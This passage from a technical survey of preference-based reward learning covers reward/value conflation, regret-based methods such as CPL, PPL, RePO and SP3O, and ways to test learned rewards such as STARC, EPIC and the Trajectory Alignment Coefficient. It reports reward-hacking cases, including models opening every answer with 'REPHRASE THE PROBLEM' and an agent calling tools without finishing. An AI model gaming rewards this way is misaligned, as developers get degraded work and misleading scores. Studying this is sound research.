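When the advantage is used as the reward, an agent that stays on the stepping stone gains 18.63 for ending there and loses 18.63 for having started there, which leaves the true reward of −1 minus the best average of 0.19. In a longer loop, the values also cancel once the agent returns to its starting point. Treating advantages as rewards therefore lowers every policy's average by the same 0.19 and doesn't change how the policies rank. If state value is used as the reward instead, the agent receives the full 18.63 every time it visits the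 stepping stone.

State value is still a good guide to the next move in this task. An agent that always tries to reach the highest-value state available goes from the common state to the stepping stone and then to the goal. Problems arise when the agent instead tries to collect as much value as possible over time.

#### One set of labels can support both

In a deterministic task, people comparing single steps from the same state give the same labels whether they judge regret or bootstrapped return, because the value of the starting state cancels. A system that gives each state one reward learns state value from these labels. If a system instead scores each action in each state separately, the labels determine only the differences between actions in the same state, so the advantage and the value of the state that each action leads to both fit the labels perfectly.

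Comparisons between segments with different starting states can settle the question, and the answer depends on how much of the starting state's value people subtract. Regret requires subtracting all of it, but participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery study subtracted only about half.

If a system learned scores in the three-state task with the weights fitted in that study, staying on the stepping stone would earn about 6.6 per step, and always moving on would earn 0.34. Subtracting half the starting value is not enough to keep the system from getting stuck. The weights come from a different task, so this calculation is weak evidence of how often real systems would get stuck, but it suggests that the harmless case depends on people judging more precisely than they did in that study.

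### How far the result reaches

The theorems about getting stuck apply only to the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Language models trained on single replies can't get stuck in this way because each reply counts as a complete task. They can still make the assistant's mistake about Alice. If labellers like a confident tone because it usually comes with a correct answer, a reward model may learn to reward the tone itself. Models can get stuck when developers add up scores over many turns or tool calls.

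There appears to be no direct test of the theorems yet, but some experiments with language models have produced similar behaviour. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that was rewarded for the quality of its intermediate steps as well as for the result. Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result, so the reward for its steps rose while the reward for its results fell. When the researchers reduced the weight on the intermediate steps to zero partway through training, the agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on results. On a fourth type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the agent trained only on results. Rewarding the means therefore helped on at least one type of task, as long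 as that reward ended early enough. The step rewards did not come from people comparing segments, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary labels produce conflation.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare value and advantage more directly. They trained language models to solve maths problems and scored each step by how likely another model, the prover, was to reach the correct answer from there. When they used this probability as an extra reward, the models learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and settled into poor solutions. A capable prover can solve the problem just as well before and after the rephrasing, so the step has a high value but an advantage close to zero. Using advantages as the extra reward avoided this failure and improved accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding only the final answer.

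However, the cause was different from the one in the three-state task. Setlur and colleagues say that correct answers would have earned more reward, but that training got stuck before the models found them. They also show that value and advantage would lead to the same updates in an idealised version of their method that sees every possible action. On the stepping stone, the agent has already found the behaviour that earns the most learned reward, so better training would not help.

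In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), develop a broader theory of faulty reward functions. They study agents that maximise a fixed reward function based on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting with no information, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Separating means from ends would not remove this risk, because the argument doesn't depend on conflation. The argument makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good others are, or at least nothing about those outside a group of equally good outcomes.

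In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points to the bootstrapped return model, which learns reward and value as separate functions, as a way to address conflation itself. The model would need different comparisons from those in the second theorem, such as pairs of segments that end in the same state. The value cancels in these pairs, so the reward can be learned from the labels.

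## Training methods that treat labels as judgements of decisions

If people judge decisions, developers could build that assumption into training instead of treating labels as judgements of summed reward. This is difficult because regret compares an action with the best alternative, and which alternative is best depends on the reward function still being learned. Finding the best policy again after every small change to the estimated rewards is quick on a small grid, but for a robot or a language model it would take a full training run each time.

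### Preparing a library of policies

Knox and colleagues do most of the calculation before they look at any labels. Their method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the white-road squares, brick squares and coins along a van's route.

1. The system generates random reward functions and finds a good policy for each. These policies form a library.
2. For each policy, it calculates how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect from every state, and after every action. These totals are called successor features, and they do not depend on the reward function.
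3. The system guesses a weight for each feature. Multiplying the totals by the weights gives the value of every policy in the library, and the highest of these stands in for the optimal value.
4. It uses these values to calculate the regret of each labelled segment, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and repeats the last two steps.

Suppose one policy in the library drives over five white squares to reach the destination and another drives over three brick squares. If the reward is −1 for each white square and −2 for each brick square, the policies are worth −5 and −6, and the estimated state value is the higher of the two, −5. If the system then changes its estimate for brick to −1, the second policy is worth −3, and the estimated state value rises to −3. The system only has to multiply and compare to make this update, without planning again.

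The result depends on which policies are in the library. If none of them takes the best route, the system underestimates the state value, and a good action that no policy takes can appear to have negative regret. Knox and colleagues say that choosing the policies and finding suitable features may both be difficult in complex tasks. The extra calculations made learning slower than with partial return, and the loss was so unstable that they kept the lowest value it reached during training.

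The method assumes that labellers recognise the best actions and ignore luck. If they judge outcomes in a task that involves chance, the developer can switch to the change in expected return. The same library can compute this change, which depends only on the segment's rewards and the values of two states. Switching doesn't help if labellers ignore the future altogether. The tests used simulated labels and the human labels from the delivery study, but only on small grids.

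### Replacing advantage with the probability of an action

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do without a reward function. Their method, CPL, relies on a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then chooses better actions more often, but not always:

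$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

With the bonus included, the state value $V^*(s)$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the denominator. Dividing by the denominator is therefore the same as subtracting $V^*(s)$ from the action value in the exponent, which gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and two actions have values of −4 and −6, the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. The advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13. They still differ by two points, although the better one is now slightly below zero.

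Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the regret model. If the labeller prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

In the grid comparison where the labeller prefers two steps towards the goal to two steps away, a half-trained policy might give each step towards the goal a probability of 0.4 and each step away 0.2. It would then take both good steps with probability 0.16 and both bad ones with probability 0.04. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 1, the predicted probability of the label is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. If training changes the step probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03.

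Training the policy this way is ordinary supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning stage afterwards. It also avoids the arbitrary constant that can trap an agent in a loop, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is widely used to train language models directly from comparisons, is the special case of this method in which segments are one step long and start in the same state.

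Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels would lead CPL to the optimal policy. With few labels, however, very different policies can fit equally well. A policy that gives each preferred step a probability of 0.2 and each rejected step 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.4 and 0.2, but it leaves 70% of the probability on unlabelled moves. To address this, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number below one. If that number is 0.5, the losses become 1.25 and 0.81, so training favours the second policy, which stays closer to the recorded behaviour.

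#### If the labels follow outcomes

CPL assumes that labellers judge regret and that the developer knows how much they discount later rewards. Because it has no planning stage, it cannot correct for labellers who count only immediate reward. In the example of the ambiguous request, guessing earns 5 points at once, while asking loses 1 point before earning 10. Labellers who compare the first replies by immediate reward prefer the guess, so CPL trains the model to guess. A system that learned those rewards and planned ahead could still find that asking is better.

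Luck causes a different error. Suppose a gamble wins 1,000 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average gain of 91, while the safe action always yields nothing. Labellers who judge results prefer the gamble only when it wins, which is in about one comparison in ten. CPL with $\alpha = 1$ therefore learns to choose the gamble about 10% of the time, however many points a win brings.

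#### Tests with simulated and human labels

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. The labels were based on regret estimates from an expert policy with a 100% success rate. The comparison method, P-IQL, fits a reward model by summing rewards and then trains a policy on it. CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison and the policies received numerical readings instead of images. With images, CPL did about as well as P-IQL on most tasks, while training 1.6 times as fast and using less than a quarter of the parameters.

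Hejna and colleagues also used human labels for two simulated walking robots. They had only 100 or 500 labels per dataset, so they trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. The table includes the Preference Transformer, a more elaborate reward model from the group that collected the labels. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and data | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
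|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert data | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert data | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another.

### Taking account of who was acting

CPL scores each action as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* instead uses the action's value for the policy that produced the recording. Suppose turning left is worth 20 points to a skilled agent but nothing to a clumsy one, while turning right is worth 10 to both. Left will look better in recordings of the skilled agent, and right in recordings of the clumsy one. A system that assumes the same optimal agent produced all the recordings has to treat this contradiction as random noise, and may learn the wrong turn.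 The researchers call this problem likelihood mismatch.

Their method, PPL, builds on the same relationship between advantage and probability:

$$-\text{regret}(s,a) = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a|s) - D(s,a)\right]$$

$D$ measures how far the agent's later choices are expected to depart from optimal ones. It is a discounted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ and are zero when the two are identical. If the agent later picks the better of two actions half the time, and the optimal policy would pick it 90% of the time, the divergence at that state is 0.51. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, this lowers the earlier action's score by 0.51.

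Running every policy onwards from every step would take too long, so PPL uses the rest of the recorded segment as its sample of what the agent does next. It also needs the probability that the original policy gave each recorded action. If that policy is unknown, PPL assumes it would always have taken the recorded actions. Whether or not the policy is known, later actions count up to twice as much as the first one during training. The original policy's probabilities only change how far ahead the preferred segment has to be.

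PPL assumes that labellers compare what this agent will achieve with what the best agent could have achieved. Labellers therefore need to know the agent's weaknesses, as in Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based model. If labellers reward luck, PPL can make the same mistake about a gamble as CPL. The version for unknown policies also makes decisions harder to distinguish from results, because when the environment involves no chance, what the agent would go on to earn is what it did earn.

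All the labels came from simulated experts that estimated regret. The researchers tested PPL on six MetaWorld tasks with four kinds of dataset, and it had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 combinations. On drawer opening, with recordings from policies of different quality and one comparison per segment, PPL succeeded 60.8% of the time and CPL 32.1%. Treating the recorded actions as certain lowered performance only slightly when the recordings came from policies of similar quality, but much more when the quality was mixed.

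### Applying regret to reasoning steps

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to text in a method called RePO. The state is the prompt and the reasoning so far, $q$, and the action is the next piece of text, $o$. Language-model training usually penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training, so the formula includes the reference model's probabilities:

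$$\text{regret}(q,o) = V^*(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o) = -\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)} - D(q,o)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that wrote the text, and $D$ again measures how far its later choices are from optimal. With this penalty, the best continuation can have negative regret, because the formula no longer measures values against the single best action.

The paper acknowledges that RePO uses regret for a different reason than PPL does. The result of adding a word to a text is certain, so a system can't mistake a writer's weakness for chance in the environment. The case for RePO instead extends the argument about imagined alternatives to unfinished reasoning, which people judge partly by how they expect it to continue.

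However, no people labelled the data. For general requests, four language models answered each of about 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. For mathematics, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the preferred solution in each pair had the correct final answer. These are outcome labels, since a lucky guess would be preferred to careful reasoning with an error in the last line. RePO can learn from them because, for complete answers to the same prompt, judging the result and judging the decision usually give the same label. The method may therefore work well whether or not people judge by regret.

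The table compares RePO with DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO can learn from separate "good" and "bad" labels and uses a different psychological theory, about gains and losses. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 use a language model to judge answers to general requests, and GSM8K and MATH measure accuracy on mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Parameters | DPO | KTO | RePO |
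|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO beats RePO in four of the seven. With the larger model, KTO beat RePO on all five mathematics tests in the main comparison. The researchers tuned only RePO for mathematics and trained it with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO training lowered the larger model's MATH score from 61.2, which suggests that DPO's settings were poor. In the paper's other comparison, DPO scored 63.7 on MATH with a model of the same size, only about two points below RePO.

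Some of RePO's gain may come from how it weights the text. RePO credits each token with the average probability of everything after it, so later tokens count many times. In a 100-token solution, the last token counts about six times as much as the first. That emphasis could help in mathematics, where the answer usually comes at the end, but a gain from this source would not be evidence about how people judge. A version that doesn't use the original writer's probabilities performed about as well as the full method on GSM8K and MATH, so knowing who wrote the text apparently added little there.

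The researchers also created comparisons by cutting the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labelling the shortened versions as worse. Adding these to the training data raised the smaller DPO model from 72.6% to 77.7% on GSM8K but left RePO at about 80%. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for finished reasoning, but the extra weight on the ending would be a simpler explanation.

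### Leaving the forecast to the labeller

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, doesn't calculate the value of alternatives at all. It assumes that labellers add up the reward in a segment and then estimate how well the agent will do if it continues as it is:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\right]$$

$L$ is the number of steps, $\pi$ is the policy the labeller is watching, and $\xi$ is the labeller's error, which is at most $\nu$ in either direction. This is a form of bootstrapped return.

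The system records the current policy, cuts the recordings into segments and shows each pair of segments to several labellers. If 40 out of 50 prefer the first segment, the logistic formula implies that its score is higher than the second's by log(40/10), or 1.39 points. The system then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to the difference, with a limit on the size of each update. Then it records the new policy and collects new labels.

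A segment that starts in a favourable state may look better than it should, but Assmus and colleagues prove that the updates still point in the right direction on average if the estimated differences are accurate. This would also make the method less sensitive to how much of the starting value people subtract, which was about half in the delivery study.

Outcome labels suit SP3O as long as they show how much better one outcome is than another. In a gamble that wins 1.1 points or loses 1 with equal probability, luck averages out over many recordings, leaving a small advantage for gambling. If the system records only which segment won each comparison, the wins and losses cancel and the advantage disappears. If labellers judge regret instead, they may give the agent credit for a position that only a better agent could use.

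Assmus and colleagues also work out how long segments should be if labellers can watch only $N$ steps in total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating the policy's value is no more than

$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{\sqrt{L\,\log(2/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\,\sqrt{N}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps reduces the remaining share of the labeller's forecasting error from 96% to 61%. But labellers then see a tenth as many segments, so the sampling term becomes about three times as large. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of feedback, as the formula predicts.

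The robot tests used simulated labellers who knew the true rewards and used the rest of the recording as their forecast. On the longest runs of three tasks, SP3O with at least one of the tested segment lengths did better than three other methods that learn without a reward model. The tests used far more feedback than people could provide. With 1,000-step runs and 50-step segments, each update requires 900 pairs with 50 answers per pair, or 4.5 million answers over 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for their simulated robots. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O is limited to situations where feedback is easy to get.

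They also trained a language model to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector to compare individual sentences. SP3O did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. The detector evaluated each sentence by itself, without predicting the text that would follow, so this experiment did not test the assumption about labellers.

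### What a higher score can show

Simulated labels that follow regret can't show whether people judge by regret. In Hejna and colleagues' robot-arm tests, CPL and P-IQL learned from the same regret labels, so the tests compared two training methods rather than the two theories. P-IQL treated advantages as rewards, which in principle leads to the same best policy.

The ranking of these methods also changed when another group repeated the comparison. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of 24 combinations, and simply imitating the preferred segments beat CPL in 21. The researchers say that their labels may have been noisier than those in the original experiments. Noise and training details were evidently enough to reverse the result, even though both groups based their labels on estimates of regret.

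CPL's poor result on one of the human datasets is also hard to interpret. Hejna and colleagues suspect that those labels did not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the score. The scores cannot test the theory if good ones count as evidence for regret and bad ones are attributed to unusual labels.

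Knox and colleagues have better evidence because they checked how well each model predicted human labels before comparing the resulting policies, though they used only a task with no randomness.

A clearer test would use a task that involves chance and two sets of human labels for the same segments, one judging results and the other judging decisions. Developers could then train each method on each set separately. If a regret-based method did better with both sets, its advantage would probably come from the training procedure. If it did better only with the judgements of decisions, its assumption about labellers would be a more likely explanation. A third set, from people who were not told which to judge, could show whether ordinary labels are closer to judgements of results or of decisions.

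## Testing a learned reward against the intended one

A reward model can predict preference labels as well as possible and still have learned the wrong quantity. Developers can therefore be misled by their usual check, which is to test the model on labels they set aside before fitting. If it predicts these held-out labels well, they conclude that it has learned what labellers care about.

In the three-state task, for example, the reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the stepping stone and 20 in the goal. The agent waits in the common state for 100 steps on average. Marklund and colleagues proved that a system that assumes summed reward learns state value in this task if labellers compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return.

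Suppose a developer holds back 1,000 of these labels, half about steps from the common state and half about steps from the stepping stone. Labellers prefer reaching the stepping stone in nearly all of the first 500 comparisons and prefer reaching the goal in about 383 of the second 500. The table compares two reward functions on these labels, using the summed-reward formula for both.

| Reward function | Labels predicted correctly | Average loss | True reward per step after training |
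|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 88% | 0.27 | −1, the worst possible |
| The labellers' true reward | 38% | 3.11 | 0.19, the best possible |

No model could predict these labels better than the one that learned state value, because the 12% it gets wrong are the labellers' random errors. The true reward function has a loss above 0.69, which is worse than guessing. A developer who trusted held-out accuracy would keep the reward function that trains the worst agent, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not help.

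In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) warn that a test set shows only that a reward model is accurate on behaviour like that in the data, while training pushes the agent towards other behaviour. The labels in the three-state task cover every state, so the learned reward fails there for a different reason.

### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward function is known, a developer can compare the learned one with it directly, but the numerical difference between them doesn't show whether they lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are almost identical numerically, yet they lead to opposite behaviour.

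STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that avoid this problem. One version starts by standardising each reward function $R$:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is any fixed policy, and $V^{\pi}$ is its state value under $R$. The result is an advantage measured against $\pi$ instead of the optimal policy. Reward shaping has no effect on it, because shaping changes the rewards and the state values by amounts that cancel. The next step divides each standardised function by its overall size, $\|c(R)\|$, and measures how far apart the results are:

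$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\,\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\,\right\|$$

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a factor of one half, which keeps the distance between 0 and 1. A distance near 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order.

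The next table applies the first step to the three-state task, with $\pi$ always moving on and a discount factor just below 1.

| State and action | True reward | Exact advantage used as reward | State value used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Stepping stone, stay | −1.19 | −1.19 | 18.25 |
| Any other action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact advantage standardises to the same numbers as the true reward, so the distance between them is 0. State value got the best possible score on the held-out labels, but its distance from the true reward is 0.996 because it rewards standing on the stepping stone, which the true reward penalises.

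Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and that when the distance is large, some policy change that is an improvement under one function does serious harm under the other.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC removes shaping by adjusting the reward for each move to account for the average reward of random moves from the states before and after that move. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

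STARC averages over chance outcomes, but EPIC doesn't, so EPIC can report a difference between two rewards that has no effect on the best policy. For example, an exact advantage gives a gamble the same score whether it wins or loses, while the true reward scores a win and a loss differently. EPIC's result is still a useful warning if the odds might change later.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance predicted the true return an agent would lose by optimising the wrong reward function, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks. The correlation was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were much less accurate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, when its real distance was 0, although the five reward functions tested were still in the expected order.

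#### What the sample of moves leaves out

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated distances between each reward function and the true reward on moves by a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained agents on each reward function and measured the agents' return under the true reward.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
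|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to score well on the measure despite being wrong. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than it does at the goal. The random policy rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on their moves. The mixture reaches the spot because the expert's moves get around the wall and the random ones then stray from the path.

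Sampling more widely creates a different problem, because EPIC's adjustment can then use moves that the environment doesn't allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may give inaccurate values for these moves because it never saw them in training. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start square, action and end square, but fewer than 400 are possible for an agent that moves one square at a time. They propose a distance that copes better with missing moves. They also object that STARC's state values can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

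Neither EPIC nor STARC changes when a constant is added to the reward at every step, so in a task that can end, the test has to include the steps after the end, each with a reward of 0.

The most serious limitation is the need for a known true reward. Gleave and colleagues accept that developers rarely have one outside benchmarks, and suggest comparing reward models from different methods or datasets. If many agree, they are more likely to be right. That reasoning fails if all the models were trained under the same wrong assumption about labellers. Ten models trained on the assumption that labellers judge summed reward could all learn state value from the same kind of labels and agree almost perfectly.

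### Comparing rankings of behaviour

A person who can't write down a reward function may still be able to rank whole behaviours. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare such a ranking with the one a reward function gives. They call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

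In the paper's example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a drive with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of ending in a crash, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average.

| Behaviour | Average return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
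| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The one disagreement matters a great deal, because an agent trained on this reward function would risk a crash rather than stay parked. The coefficient doesn't reflect the importance of this disagreement because it counts every pair equally.

In the three-state task, someone could rank three long recordings. The true reward ranks always moving on first, never leaving the common state second, and standing on the stepping stone last. State value puts standing on the stepping stone first, which reverses two of the three pairs and gives a coefficient of −0.33. Longer recordings reveal the error because the stepping stone's value is added again at every step.

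Exact advantages would give a coefficient of 1 here. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping does not affect the coefficient when the behaviours in each pair have the same starting state, or the same odds of each starting state. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the order of a pair by adding more to one behaviour's total reward than to the other's.

The coefficient compares returns, so it can give a correct reward function a lower score if the person is judging decisions. For example, the true reward gives a lost gamble −10 points and playing safe 0, but a person may rank the gamble higher because it was a sensible choice. Ranking policies by their odds, as in the driving example, avoids this problem because luck averages out.

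#### Whether the coefficient helps developers

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task where an agent must find food and water. Everyone saw 12 recordings ranked by an "expert". Without the coefficient, participants picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and with it they did so 93% of the time. The expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient is useful when the ranking is right, but not how well people rank.

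In this task, twelve recordings gave almost the same coefficients as 1,200, but the recordings have to show varied behaviour. Recordings of similar behaviour can miss errors in the learned reward for other behaviour, so the researchers recorded agents partly trained on different reward functions.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, using one person's judgements of 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not (p = 0.042). The groups had only six and five people, and results varied widely within each.

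The practitioners changed the weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers also developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a system can use as its training loss:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \text{average of } y\tanh\left(\alpha\,[\,G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)\,]\right)$$

$G$ is the return the reward model gives each behaviour, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. Labels that the model gets badly wrong have a strong effect on training under cross-entropy, but little effect under this loss because it levels off. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, using this loss led to a much higher weight on progress along the track, and average lap times of 271 seconds instead of 278. In the landing task, the success rates were 70% and 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

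Ignoring persistent disagreements helps if they are mistakes. But if labellers are judging a different quantity from the one assumed in the model, ignoring them discards the evidence of this. Once a system has trained on the coefficient, a developer also needs rankings of new behaviour to test it.

### Asking a few well-chosen questions

Random comparisons often repeat the same information. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for a short "driver's test" that any agent must pass. It assumes that the person's and the agent's rewards are weighted sums of the same features, and that the agent acts optimally for its own weights.

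1. The tester finds the best policy under the person's reward function.
2. For every state, the tester calculates how the expected total of each feature differs between a best action and each worse one. Each difference becomes a row of a table, $\Delta$.
3. The tester removes rows that add nothing new.
4. The agent passes if its own weights, $w'$, give every remaining row a positive total, written $\Delta w' > 0$.

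An agent that passes the test prefers the person's best action wherever the choice of action matters. The total must be strictly positive because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the right one, and would pass a looser test.

In the three-state task, the test compares the reward per step for always moving on with the reward for waiting in the common state and for standing on the stepping stone. Under the true reward, moving on earns 0.19, waiting earns 0, and standing on the stepping stone earns −1, so moving on earns the most. Under state value, moving on earns 0.38 and waiting earns 0, but standing on the stepping stone earns 18.63, so the error shows up only in the comparison with the stepping stone.

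The tester doesn't need to see the weights if the agent can report which of two behaviours it prefers. In one island task, the agent should reach a green square, avoid long detours and stay out of the water. Two questions were enough to test this. One checked that the agent preferred finishing to wandering, and the other that it preferred land to water. Asking only what the agent would do in a given state can't prove that it is aligned, because it might act differently next time.

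This version of the test requires the true reward function. When the person can't state it, Brown and colleagues build an approximate test from the person's own comparisons. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, a six-question test classified every reward function correctly, but accuracy was 72% in a small pilot with human labels. Any confusion about what people were judging also affects a test built from their comparisons. If they judged short clips by where the car ended up, the test could pass a reward function that had learned state value.

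### Checks on the scores themselves

Some checks need only the learned scores and a description of the task. Since the best action in any state has an advantage of 0, a developer can look for states where the highest learned score is far from 0.

Scores can pass this check and still be wrong. A function that gives every action 0 passes, and so does any function once the developer subtracts each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. Scores that fail are not advantages, but they may still be right. The true reward in the three-state task fails because its highest values in the three states are 0, −1 and 20.

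The other check looks for the loop with the highest total score, which shows whether the agent has a reason never to finish. If the task involves chance, Knox and colleagues suggest looking for the policy with the highest average score instead. The developer then only has to judge whether the agent should behave that way forever. Under state value, the best policy in the three-state task is to stand on the stepping stone, and anyone who knows the agent is supposed to reach the goal can see that this is wrong.

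A developer can't list every loop in a conversation, but can add a pointless question or a repeated tool call to a transcript and see whether the total score rises. This test detects rewards for delay, but not a reward model that scores a wrong answer above the right one in a conversation of normal length.

### Training an agent and watching it

The most direct test is to train an agent on the learned reward and look at what it does. This requires someone who can recognise bad behaviour, but not a true reward function. Training also pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, so it can expose faults that a fixed set of recordings may miss. An agent trained on Mirage would have a strong incentive to find the spot that the random policy and the expert missed.

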